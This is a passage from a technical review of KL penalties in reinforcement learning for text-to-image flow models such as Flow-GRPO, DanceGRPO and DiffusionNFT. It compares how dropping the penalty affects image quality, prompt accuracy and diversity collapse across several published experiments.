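where Δ points from the old policy's prediction towards the better images. A larger β makes the change smaller. In Flow-GRPO, a larger β also makes training more cautious, but it pulls the model towards the base model, whereas in DiffusionNFT it keeps the model near the old policy. In the published algorithm, the base model supplies only the starting weights, and the loss contains no comparison with it. The old policy follows the trained model gradually, as a moving average of its weights.

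*DiffusionART* (2026), which builds on DiffusionNFT, calls this family forward-process optimisation because it trains on finished images with noise added to them. Flow-GRPO belongs to the reverse-process family, which trains on the steps that lead from noise to an image, and the per-step KL formula applies to those steps. A forward-process method doesn't need to record sampling steps, so a developer who wanted to keep the trained model near the base model would have to add a separate penalty, for example on the difference between the velocities the two models predict.

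The *GRPO-Guard* paper, which proposed the modified clipping method that verl-omni documents, makes the most explicit case for dropping the KL term. It acknowledges that a KL penalty reduces reward hacking, but argues that the penalty acts on useful and harmful updates alike, and so slows improvement in both the training reward and real quality. It proposes fixing the clipping rule to stop only harmful updates, and its main experiments omit the KL term.

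| Method | Training reward | KL weight β | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOK | ImageReward | Above zero | Avoid overfitting to the reward |
| DDPO | File size, Aesthetic Score, match to the prompt | 0 | A KL penalty may be equivalent to early stopping |
| PRDP | Aesthetic Score, in the KL experiment | 10, on a different scale | Preserve abilities and stay where the reward model is accurate |
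| Flow-GRPO | Object check, text check | 0.04 | Prevent loss of image quality |
| Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 0.01 | Prevent diversity collapse |
| DanceGRPO | HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score for images, VideoAlign for video | 0 | "Minimal performance differences" |
| MixGRPO | Human-preference models | In the objective, but the method section gives no value | Follows Flow-GRPO's formulation |
| DiffusionNFT | Object check and several others | No KL term in the published algorithm; its β has another meaning | None stated with the algorithm |
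| GRPO-Guard, main experiments | Object check, text check, PickScore | 0 | The penalty slows learning |
| GRPO-Guard, extra comparison | Text check | 0 and 0.04 | Test the method against a KL penalty |

The type of reward doesn't predict whether a paper keeps the KL term. DPOK and DanceGRPO differ on this even though both train with rewards from human-preference models, and Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard differ even though both train on the object check.

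### Which Flow-GRPO is the baseline?

These differences matter most when a paper compares its new method with "Flow-GRPO". Liu and colleagues recommend keeping the KL term, but other researchers sometimes drop it (β = 0) and still call the method Flow-GRPO.

*GRPO-Guard* uses Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both without a KL term, as baselines in its main experiments. DanceGRPO was published without the term, but the KL-free version of Flow-GRPO is the variant that Liu and colleagues ran to show what goes wrong when the term is missing. Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images on each of the object and text tasks and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's to the baseline's, both for image quality and overall. The paper concludes that the baselines suffer from severe over-optimisation. These comparisons show that the new clipping rule improves KL-free training, but not that people would prefer GRPO-Guard's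 images to those of Flow-GRPO with β = 0.04.

The paper's supplement has a partial answer. Apparently at a reviewer's request, it compares Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard on the text task, each with and without a KL term at β = 0.04. The supplement uses "Flow-GRPO" for the KL-free version, so the version closest to the original is the one labelled "Flow-GRPO + KL". Adding the term slowed Flow-GRPO substantially. GRPO-Guard learned faster and reached a higher held-out score, and it also beat Flow-GRPO when both had the KL term. The comparison covers only one task and one value of β, and it uses an automatic score (PickScore) instead of human judges.

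Conversely, a baseline that keeps the KL term makes a new KL-free method look faster. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT raised the object score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. They give no β for Flow-GRPO in their headline comparison, but if it was 0.04, the penalty accounts for some of the gap. DiffusionNFT also starts from a lower score, 0.24 instead of the usual 0.63, because it trains without classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt.

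MixGRPO's main comparison is easier to interpret. Li and colleagues compare MixGRPO with DanceGRPO under DanceGRPO's official settings, which omit the KL term, and report nearly 50% less training time. Removing a KL penalty can't explain the reduction, because the baseline didn't have one.

*Flow-GRPO* reports results with and without the KL term. The main scores come from runs that include it. Liu and colleagues left it out when they tested cutting sampling from 40 steps to 10, so the more than fourfold speed-up was measured without the penalty. Adding the penalty could change that figure, since it slows early training.

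The name DDPO has also become ambiguous. *MIRO* (2025), which proposes giving the generator reward scores as input during pretraining, writes DDPO's objective with a KL term. It then argues that the reward and the penalty pull the model in opposite directions when high-reward images are rare under the base model. That criticism applies to DPOK but not to Black and colleagues' DDPO, which has no KL penalty.

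When a paper doesn't state β, readers can't tell from the task score whether it ran Flow-GRPO with the KL term, since Liu and colleagues reached an object score of 0.95 both with and without it. Held-out image quality is a better clue. If a "Flow-GRPO" baseline trained on an object check reaches a high score but its images have clearly deteriorated, it probably ran without the KL term.

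## What happens without the KL term when the reward checks objects or text?

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium learns to place objects and spell signs about equally well with and without the KL term, but without it the pictures deteriorate in ways that an object detector or text reader misses. The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran both tasks once with β = 0.04 and once with β = 0.

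### The same task scores, worse pictures

On the object task, both runs reached a GenEval score of 0.95. Liu and colleagues then scored both models' DrawBench images with held-out metrics.

| Metric | Base model | Trained without KL | Trained with KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (the training task) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
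| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 |

The clearest damage is to technical quality, as measured by DeQA. The model trained without the KL penalty scored 1.3 points below the base model, while the one trained with it stayed within 0.06 points. The 1.21-point gap in PickScore is also large. PickScore predicts that a user would choose an image with that lead over another for the same prompt about 77% of the time.

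Because the two models have the same object score, these differences can't come from one run having raised the reward more. Comparing the models after an equal number of updates would be less informative, because the KL-free model would usually have a higher reward and its pictures might look worse for that reason alone.

ImageReward fell by half without the KL term and rose above the base model's score with it. The metric depends partly on how well an image matches its prompt, and some DrawBench prompts ask for particular counts or positions, so the model trained with the penalty probably scored higher because it followed those prompts better. The model trained without the penalty presumably learned to follow them too, but the worse look of its images lowered its score by more than this raised it.

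Judging by the DrawBench scores, the KL penalty mostly protected other kinds of picture too, even though it was computed only on the training prompts. The Aesthetic Score still fell from 5.39 to 5.25.

The text task shows the same pattern, with a smaller loss of image quality. Accuracy was 0.93 without the KL term and 0.92 with it, while DeQA was 3.66 without it and 4.06 with it. That loss of about 0.4 points in technical quality is less than a third of the loss on the object task. The prompts may be part of the reason, since the text prompts describe more of a scene than "a photo of a bench" does. Another possible reason is that letters have to stay sharp enough for the software to read.

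"Accuracy" here means average partial credit, so it can be high even when many images contain spelling errors. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) scored the released text checkpoint on 200 test prompts. The checkpoint's average reward was 0.92, but it spelled the whole string correctly in only 64% of images, up from 19% for the base model.

### How far other runs agree

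He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained KL-free models from the same base model and also found high task scores with worse pictures. Their object run reached a task score of 0.95 after 2,000 steps, while its score on HPSv3, a recent model of human preference, fell from 9.70 to 6.73. Its ImageReward score fell from 0.83 to 0.73, a much smaller drop than Liu and colleagues saw. The two teams' scores for the base model differ slightly, so the measurements aren't strictly comparable, but how much the pictures worsen seems to vary between runs.

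The text run by He and colleagues shows a different kind of loss, in which the model became somewhat worse at drawing the right objects as it learned to spell. After 600 steps without the KL term, it scored 0.93 on text, but its GenEval score had dropped from 0.63 to 0.52. The KL penalty is supposed to reduce this catastrophic forgetting.

The best evidence on whether the KL penalty prevents forgetting comes from two further text runs in which He and colleagues stopped dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation. The object score ended at 0.57 without the penalty (β = 0) and at 0.64, about where it began, with it (β = 0.01). But the run with the penalty also learned less in the same 600 steps, scoring 0.86 on text against 0.92, so the penalty may have prevented some forgetting simply by slowing the training.

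*GDRO* (2026), a paper on an alternative training method, describes the images its Flow-GRPO baseline produces at high reward. Object prompts give almost flat drawings, and text prompts give giant lettering with most of the surrounding detail gone. Both changes suit the reward, because an isolated object on a plain background is easy to detect and huge letters are easy to read. Such severe deterioration suggests that the baseline ran without the KL term, or with a very weak one.

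In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), human evaluators saw a similar trade-off on the text task. After training on the text-reading reward, Stable Diffusion 3 matched the prompt better than the original model did, but its images looked less attractive. This confirms that people can see the damage text rewards do. It doesn't show how much of that damage a KL term would prevent, because the comparison wasn't between models trained with and without one.

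The amount of damage also depends on the rest of the algorithm. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) introduces VGPO, a modified form of Flow-GRPO. Without a KL term, VGPO reached 0.97 on the object task and averaged 9% higher than KL-free Flow-GRPO across five quality and preference metrics. Adding the KL term to Flow-GRPO raises the same average by about 12%. The average combines metrics on different scales, and PickScore makes up two-thirds of it, so these percentages are rough. Still, a better algorithm seems to recover a good part of what Flow-GRPO loses without the penalty.

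### A different kind of flow model

Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on a discrete flow model in *dFlowGRPO*. Such a model represents a picture as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model represents text, and generates it by repeatedly replacing tokens according to learned probabilities. Every step is already random, so GRPO doesn't require turning an ODE into an SDE first. Their base model, FUDOKI, makes 384 × 384 images from 576 tokens.

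Wan and colleagues trained FUDOKI on the object check without the KL penalty (β = 0) and with it (β = 0.01). The two learning curves were similar, and both models scored 0.93 after 3,300 updates. On DrawBench, the model trained with the penalty did significantly better on most of the other metrics. So the pattern from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also appears in a generator with a different architecture and sampling method.

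The KL-free run did more harm in Liu and colleagues' experiment than in Wan and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues' KL-free model fell below its base on every held-out metric, whereas the KL-free FUDOKI improved on its base on five of them and fell slightly on the Aesthetic Score. A weak starting point may partly explain FUDOKI's result. Wan and colleagues used no classifier-free guidance in training or evaluation, and without it FUDOKI's object score is 0.61 instead of the published 0.77. A base model running below its usual level leaves more room for reinforcement learning to improve the images, which can hide damage.

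*dFlowGRPO* also doesn't define its penalty clearly. The objective measures divergence from the reference model, but the formula for estimating it contains the probability ratio between the current model and the old policy. As with MixGRPO, this may be a notation error. If the code follows the printed formula, the better images with β = 0.01 would be evidence for a different penalty from the usual KL term.

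### Prompt by prompt

An average can stay the same while a model gets much better at some prompts and much worse at others. Zhang and Liu looked for such changes in the checkpoints that Liu and colleagues released for the object task, one trained with the KL term and one without.

The evaluation used GenEval's 553 official prompts, none of which is among the 33,199 distinct training prompts. For each prompt, each model made 32 images from the same 32 starting noises. The sampler was deterministic, so any difference between two models' images for the same prompt and starting noise comes from the training.

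Zhang and Liu also used a stricter scoring rule. GenEval's official rule usually accepts an image with more objects than the prompt requested, but theirs requires the exact number. This lowers the base model's score from 0.64 to 0.51 but the trained models' scores by only 0.02 or 0.03, because the trained models generate extra objects much less often. The table gives the share of images that pass the strict rule.

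| Skill | Base model | With KL | Without KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Two objects, each with a colour | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The two trained models perform similarly on each skill, but their success rates differ by more than 0.1 on 117 of the 553 prompts. The KL-free model is better on 62 of these and worse on 55, so the differences almost cancel and leave it ahead by 0.006 on average.

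Some of the 117 are surely noise. If two models each passed a prompt 90% of the time, independent samples of 32 images would show a gap this large about one time in seven. But chance can't produce the extreme cases. The next table gives the number of correct images out of 32 for some of them, and for two prompts on which the KL term made no difference.

| Prompt ("a photo of ...") | Base model | With KL | Without KL |
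|---|---|---|---|
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| an orange handbag and a green carrot | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| a red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |
| a tie right of a baseball bat | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| a fork above a hair drier | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| a black kite and a green bear | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model trained without the KL term scored more than 0.1 below the base model on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the model trained with it. That one, "a person and a snowboard", went from 25 correct images to 21, which could easily be chance. Several of the drops without the KL term are far too large to be chance, such as the fall from 24 correct images to 9 for the red umbrella and blue couch. The model trained with the KL term improved on the base model for nine of the ten prompts, so the prompts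 were learnable. Eight of the ten specify a colour, even though the model trained without the KL term did better on single-colour prompts overall.

Zhang and Liu also report that the KL-free images all have the same pale background and that different seeds for a prompt collapse onto nearly identical compositions. For the prompt "A cow and a horse", for example, training with the KL term raised the number of successful images from 9 to 30 out of 32. Without the term, the seeds converged on one composition that usually fails.

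This collapse may explain why the prompt scores vary so widely while the average barely changes. A model that draws nearly the same picture for every seed will get nearly all of a prompt's pictures right or nearly all wrong, whereas one that varies its pictures will usually get some right and some wrong. The KL-free checkpoint never solved two of the 100 position prompts in 32 attempts, although the base model had solved both at least once and the checkpoint trained with the penalty solved all 100.

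### What the penalty protects

The KL penalty can keep a model drawing what the base model drew, even when the reward counts it as wrong. When prompted for a purple bear, the base model draws a purple toy. GenEval's detector has separate categories for bears and teddy bears, so it labels the picture "teddy bear" and the picture fails. When Zhang and Liu scored the pictures against the teddy bear category instead, every one passed. The model trained with the KL term still draws the toy, while the one trained without it draws the animal, always in the same pale style, and gets a full score.

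The prompt "a brown orange" gives a similar result. The base model and the model trained with the penalty draw an orange-colored orange, while the KL-free model draws a dried slice, which is brown.

Zhang and Liu interpret the KL penalty as preserving whatever the base model does unless the reward pushes hard enough against it. The penalty preserves natural backgrounds and varied compositions, which the reward doesn't measure, but also interpretations of the prompt that the reward scores low. Without the penalty, the model can learn to draw the kind of bear the detector accepts, but its backgrounds and compositions can also drift.

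A toy is arguably a valid interpretation of "a purple bear", since real bears aren't purple and the user may well want a toy. On that prompt, the KL term preserved a reasonable picture that is marked wrong because of a quirk in the detector's categories, and the KL-free model's gain is partly an adaptation to the test. The brown orange is a clearer failure, because the prompt asked for a colour and the model didn't produce it.

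Zhang and Liu explain these cases by how training on some prompts affects others. When many prompts fail for the same reason, successes on some of them change the shared weights in a way that helps the others too. If a failure comes from how the model understands one word, they argue, nothing learned on other prompts helps correct it, and the KL term penalizes changing that understanding wherever the word occurs.

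The second half of that explanation fits the results better than the first. "A purple bear" was not a training prompt, but the KL-free model still learned to draw the animal on all 32 seeds. It must have learned this from other prompts, perhaps ones with coloured bears next to something else. Other prompts therefore did affect how the model drew this one, and the penalty was apparently strong enough to cancel that effect. Removing the penalty does not always change how a model interprets a word, though. For "a black kite and a green bear", all three models draw the kite as a bird.

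With the KL penalty at β = 0.04, the model still learned spatial layouts that its base model failed to produce. On the position prompts, the base model arranges objects as requested in only 16% of its images, and it failed all 128 attempts on each of eleven prompts. The model trained with the KL term succeeds on those eleven 92% of the time. This result runs counter to He and colleagues' argument that a constant penalty keeps a model near its base and prevents it from finding behaviour that the base lacks.

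A likely reason is that some changes are rewarded more often than others. Position prompts make up 41% of the training samples, so the model is often rewarded for putting one object to the left of another, while a new reading of "bear" is rewarded on far fewer prompts. Flow-GRPO's penalty may also restrict layout changes less because it is weakest in the early, noisy steps that largely determine the layout. A pale background directly adds little or no reward, so even a weak penalty can be enough to prevent it.

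The model learned to solve slightly more new prompts without the KL term. The base model never solved 47 of the 553 prompts in 32 attempts. The checkpoint trained with the penalty solved 43 of these at least once, with an average success rate of 0.72 over the 47, while the KL-free checkpoint solved 45, with an average of 0.80. The difference comes mainly from prompts that involve colours. Both checkpoints solved all 31 position prompts in the group, at rates of 0.93 and 0.92.

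Much of the improvement is possible without training. Zhang and Liu calculated that making eight images per prompt with the base model and keeping one that the detector accepted would recover 73% of the improvement from training with the KL term, or 90% if the position prompts are left out. This requires eight times as much sampling, but it leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so there is no drift for a KL term to prevent. On the position prompts, selection would recover only 41% of the improvement, so training adds something there that selection can't easily replace.

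The comparison of the two checkpoints calls for caution because it covers one base model and one released checkpoint per setting. Two runs that both used the KL term but different random seeds might also disagree on dozens of prompts, and Zhang and Liu had no such pair to check. Their own smaller training runs all used β = 0.04, so they don't provide another comparison with and without the KL term. Both checkpoints come from the end of training, so they can't show when the backgrounds turned pale or how good the KL-free model was before that.

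Another limitation is that the same detector supplied the training reward and scored the images, and no person rated them. An image that exploits the detector's weaknesses counts as a success for either model. The success rates are therefore less reliable than the visible changes, because pale backgrounds and repeated compositions across many prompts are hard to explain as scoring errors.

### Diversity falls with the penalty too

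The model trained with the KL term also makes less varied pictures than its base. Zhang and Liu measured this with DINOv2, a vision network that converts an image into a list of numbers describing its content. Across 200 prompts with eight seeds each, the average distance between two images generated from the same prompt was 0.36 for the base model and 0.24 for the KL-trained model.

The distance fell almost as much among correct images alone, from 0.34 to 0.24, on the 127 prompts where both models had at least three correct images. Failed images are left out of this comparison because they go wrong in many different ways, so a model that fails less often will look less diverse, and that part of the fall could be harmless. On position prompts, the checkpoint trained with the penalty tends to put the two objects apart on a plain background, in nearly the same arrangement for every seed.

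This differs from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, where equally rewarded images keep the proportions they had in the base model. In Zhang and Liu's explanation, training makes the paths that led to successful images more probable. Because the network's predictions change smoothly with the starting noise, neighbouring seeds move towards the same images. Seeds that used to fail then produce near-copies of another seed's success, which raises the success rate and reduces diversity.

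Zhang and Liu give no diversity figure for the KL-free checkpoint, so it is unclear how much the penalty affects diversity. In their KL-free object run, He and colleagues measured diversity with a newer version of the same vision network. It fell 29%, from 21.84 to 15.6, which is no worse than the 33% drop Zhang and Liu found with the KL term. The two studies used different measures and training runs, so this comparison doesn't show that the penalty has no effect, but it also doesn't support the idea that β = 0.04 preserves diversity on this task.

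Another pair of runs by He and colleagues is more favourable to the penalty. Without division by the standard deviation, diversity after 2,000 steps was 21.73 with β = 0.01, almost the same as the base model's, and 15.91 with β = 0. But the object score reached only 0.81 with the penalty, against 0.94 without it. Diversity tends to fall as the success rate rises, so the gap might have narrowed if the run with the penalty had continued to 0.94.

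## What happens without it when the reward predicts human preference?

When the reward is a human-preference model, dropping the KL term does much less harm to the quality of individual pictures. Instead, the model loses variety, and different seeds start to give much the same picture. Liu and colleagues found this when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, once with β = 0.01 and once with β = 0.

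### High scores, nearly identical pictures

The first row of the table gives the training reward on test prompts. The other rows are held-out metrics on DrawBench.

| Metric | Base model | Trained without KL | Trained with KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (the training reward) | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 6.15 | 5.92 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.16 | 4.22 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
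| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.57 | 3.66 |

The two runs raised the reward almost equally. The KL-free model's PickScore was 0.10 higher, which corresponds to a predicted chance of about 52% that a user would choose its image over the other model's. Both models also beat the base model on every held-out metric. The KL-free model lost 1.3 points of DeQA on the object task but gained 0.09 here.

The images differ far more than you would expect from these numbers. Without the KL term, the outputs converged on a single style and different seeds gave nearly identical results, while outputs trained with it stayed varied. Liu and colleagues show sample images but give no diversity score, so their experiment establishes that the collapse happens but not how large it is.

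### Why the held-out metrics miss the collapse

Liu and colleagues suspect that image quality appears unharmed because the held-out metrics overlap with PickScore, so a change that raises PickScore will often raise them too.

Overlap explains the DeQA result less well, because DeQA rates only technical quality. The DeQA score probably held up because PickScore, unlike an object detector, responds to how a picture looks.

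Even a completely independent metric would not detect the loss of variety if it scored images one at a time. Suppose one model draws eight different scenes for "a woman on top of a horse", with scores from 23.2 to 23.8 and an average of 23.5. A second model draws the same picture eight times and has a higher average, because that picture scores 23.6. The average score is Σ p(x)·m(x), where p(x) is the probability of image x and m(x) is its score, so it is highest when a model produces only the best-scoring image. An average of this kind therefore gives no credit for variety itself, and it can rise when a model collapses.

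Diversity collapse under preference rewards is now called preference mode collapse. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes DivGenBench as the first benchmark designed to measure it.

### DanceGRPO's KL-free runs on FLUX

Xue and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev without a KL term, first on HPS-v2.1 alone and then on HPS-v2.1 together with the CLIP score. HPS-v2.1 is a human-preference model built on CLIP, and the CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. The table gives PickScore at a hundredth of Liu and colleagues' scale.

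| Model | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| Trained on HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| Trained on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

Training on HPS-v2.1 alone made the model worse at following prompts. Its GenEval score fell by about ten percentage points, and its CLIP score fell too. PickScore still rose, which is another example of one preference model's score not reflecting the damage done by training on another.

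Adding the CLIP reward reversed both losses and gave up a little under half of the gain in HPS-v2.1. The higher CLIP score is unsurprising, since training now maximised it, but GenEval was not part of the reward and still ended above the base model's score. Xue and colleagues normalise each reward within the group and then add the two advantages:

A = (r_HPS − mean) / std + (r_CLIP − mean) / std

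This gives both rewards equal weight even though their raw scores have different ranges. An image that has lurid colours but doesn't match the prompt now scores higher on the first reward and lower on the second.

The second reward therefore partly replaces a KL term, but it protects only what CLIP can recognise. It also scores images one at a time, so it doesn't reward variety. *DanceGRPO* includes an appendix figure comparing images of a boy cycling on a country road from before and after training. Xue and colleagues note in the caption that different seeds tend to generate similar images after training.

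This happened even though DanceGRPO starts all images in a group from the same noise. It never compares images from different starting noises, so it doesn't directly reward one starting noise's composition over another's. But every starting noise goes through the same network, so a change that raises the reward for one can carry over to the rest.

Artists consistently preferred the trained models' outputs, including on 240 prompts for FLUX. The paper doesn't specify which of the two trained FLUX models the artists judged. It also doesn't include a matching FLUX run with a KL term, so these results can't show how much the penalty would have reduced the fall in GenEval or the similarity between seeds.

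### The faults depend on the reward

Different rewards cause different faults in a generator's images. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which produces an image as a sequence of tokens, on each of several rewards. Training on HPS gave vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, with less accurate objects. Training on an object detector, or on a vision-language model that judges whether the image fits the prompt, gave simple scenes centred on the requested objects. These pictures matched their prompts better but were less varied and less realistic.

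Structural faults such as duplicated limbs appeared under every reward, and one image showed a human body with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the object detector gave steadier gains, but the images still had overly strong colours and structural faults.

Hong and colleagues don't say whether they used a KL term, and Janus-Pro isn't a flow-matching model. Their results are evidence about what the rewards encourage but can't show what removing the penalty does.

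The same paper's comparison of model sizes helps interpret DanceGRPO. It uses WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates images for prompt consistency, realism and aesthetic quality.

| Model | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Janus-Pro-1B trained on HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro-7B trained on HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
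| Janus-Pro-7B trained on HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

HPS alone improved the small model on all three ratings but made the large one less realistic. DanceGRPO's results are similar. Training on HPS-v2.1 alone raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a much older generator, from 0.421 to 0.521, but lowered FLUX's score. In both papers, adding a second reward for matching the prompt removed the losses in the stronger model.

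A plausible reason is that a weak generator makes many obvious mistakes and can easily raise its preference score by correcting them. A strong generator has fewer mistakes left to correct, so more of its further gains come from exaggerating whatever the scorer rewards. If so, the KL penalty should be more useful on a strong generator than on a weak one, though none of these runs tests this.

### How seeds converge although the noise is fixed

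Collapse is puzzling at first, because reinforcement learning doesn't reduce the randomness of the sampling steps. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, analyse this using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a Gaussian step with d dimensions and variance σ_t²·h, the entropy is

(d/2)·log(2πe·σ_t²·h)

Training changes only the mean of each step, and the mean doesn't appear in this formula, so every step keeps exactly the entropy it had in the base model. The entropy of the whole path from noise to image also stays the same, because it is the entropy of the starting noise plus that of the steps.

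In a language model, the distribution over the next token can narrow during training, and developers sometimes add an entropy bonus to prevent this. The same bonus can't work in a flow model because the entropy of each step is constant.

The finished pictures can still become alike, because the means of the sampling steps can bring different paths closer together. For example, a "picture" could be a single number x drawn from a standard Gaussian, with one sampling step that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the model leaves the mean at x, the results have a standard deviation of about 1. If training changes the mean to 0.1·x, the standard deviation falls to 0.14, because the step moves nearly all starting points close to zero while adding the same noise as before.

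Images can also converge under the deterministic sampler used for evaluation. The learned velocity can bring the images from different starting noises arbitrarily close together. They can't be identical, because the paths of a well-behaved ODE never meet.

Similar-looking images can also differ in many small ways. When Tan and colleagues trained on PickScore, the variance they tracked in the latent stayed nearly constant, while the variance in PickScore's features fell. In their example, making the eyes in a portrait slightly larger shifts the latent but barely changes the content.

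What makes the paths converge is the reward. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, divide the possible images for a prompt into modes, such as different compositions or styles. If mode k has a share w_k of the images and an average reward r_k, its share changes at the rate

dw_k/dt = w_k·(r_k − r_mean)

where r_mean is the average over all images. For two modes whose rewards differ by 0.1, the ratio of their shares grows as e^(0.1·t). Starting from equal shares, it reaches about 148 to 1 at t = 50 and 22,000 to 1 at t = 100. The size of the gap affects only how long this takes. A preference model almost always scores one mode slightly higher, so without any penalty that mode eventually takes over.

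Unlike an entropy bonus, the KL term responds to converging paths, because it compares the means. In the one-number example, if the base model leaves the mean at x and the trained model moves it to 0.1·x, the squared difference averages 0.81. Dividing by twice the noise variance gives a KL divergence of 40.5. Even at β = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.4, which is substantial compared with an advantage of one standard deviation.

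### Measuring the collapse with and without the penalty

Tan and colleagues also measured the collapse by training FLUX.1-dev on PickScore with 37,523 prompts, once without a KL term and once with β = 0.001. To measure diversity, they generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and compared the images using features from DINO, a vision network, and from CLIP. They report the typical distance between images and the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different images a set contains. The score is 1 if all 100 images are the same and 100 if none resembles another.

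The last column of the table is for a third run, in which Tan and colleagues replaced the KL term with their own diversity bonus.

| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | Without KL | With KL | With diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (the training reward) | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.233 | 0.240 |
| ImageReward | 1.089 | 1.375 | 1.289 | 1.446 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.312 | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.338 |
| DINO distance | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
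| CLIP distance | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Vendi score, DINO | 5.14 | 2.82 | 3.64 | 4.10 |
| Vendi score, CLIP | 2.61 | 1.69 | 2.02 | 2.71 |

Training without the KL penalty cut the DINO Vendi score, a measure of image diversity, from 5.1 to 2.8, while every preference score in the table rose. For comparison, Tan and colleagues measured 2.77 for Qwen-Image, a released generator that had received preference training, and 8.50 for the older SDXL, which had not.

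The KL term recovered between 35% and 44% of the lost diversity, depending on the measure, but the model gained only about 40% as much PickScore as the KL-free one. This is a poor tradeoff, because a model 40% of the way from the base to the KL-free model on every measure would have a DINO Vendi score of about 4.2, above the KL run's 3.64. A real checkpoint of the KL-free run might score lower than 4.2, though, since diversity may fall faster than the reward rises early in training.

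The penalty worked much better for Liu and colleagues than for Tan and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' KL run achieved 94% of the KL-free run's gain in PickScore and kept its images varied. Training length may explain part of the difference, because Tan and colleagues may have compared their two runs before the slower KL run had caught up. The base models also differ, and the two values of β may not be comparable across codebases. Each team reports only one run per setting, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

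The diversity bonus rewards what Tan and colleagues call perceptual entropy. For each sampling step, they decode the noisy result and the old policy's predicted mean into pictures, and pass both through a frozen vision encoder, φ. Apart from a constant, the perceptual entropy is the average of

‖φ(x_next) − φ(μ_old)‖² / (2σ_t²·h)

This quantity is high when the noise added in a step changes what the picture appears to show. It can fall as the images become alike, even though the noise level is fixed, and in Tan and colleagues' runs it fell as the reward rose. They add it to each image's reward with a weight λ before computing the advantages, because training was unstable when they made it a separate term in the objective. The extra computation lengthens each iteration by only 1% to 3%.

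With λ = 0.05, the run in the table scored higher than the KL run on both reward and diversity. With λ = 0.10, the DINO Vendi score rose to 6.41, above the base model's 5.14, and PickScore was 0.235, still slightly higher than in the KL run.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with perception. Tan and colleagues measured a DINO distance of 0.66 with perceptual entropy in the bonus, 0.61 with ordinary entropy in its place, and 0.54 with no bonus. According to their proof, ordinary entropy is constant, so it shouldn't help. The rise from 0.54 to 0.61 could be due to variation between runs, or the bonus may have slowed the collapse by adding noise to the rewards.

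The size of the gain also depends on the encoder used to measure it. The λ = 0.10 run used PickScore's encoder, a version of CLIP, and the CLIP Vendi score rose to 6.73, more than two and a half times the base model's. The DINO score rose by only a quarter.

A small user study avoids this problem. Twenty volunteers made 100 judgements in all, comparing sets of images from the model trained with the bonus with sets from Flow-GRPO. They found the bonus model's images more diverse in 82% of judgements and preferred them overall in 64%. The two models were close on quality, with 38% of judgements favouring the bonus model and 43% favouring Flow-GRPO. So people notice and dislike the collapse when they see several images together.

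### Why the penalty protects variety only partly

The KL term is weakest in the sampling steps that most affect diversity. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues let images share their first few steps and then continue separately, and measured how similar the results were. The first third of the steps, where the noise is strongest, accounted for about 66% of the total change in diversity.

Their method therefore constrains the early steps more strongly than the later ones. It also gives extra reward to images of a kind rare in their group. Together, these changes raised semantic diversity by 13% to 18% at matched quality, so the gain can't be credited to the stronger early constraint alone.

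Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give a different reason. Training computes the penalty only on images that the current model generates. Once the model stops producing some kind of picture, they argue, the penalty gives no signal to bring it back. Their method, DRIFT, which among other changes rewards differences between images in a group, kept more diversity than GRPO with a KL term at the same reward.

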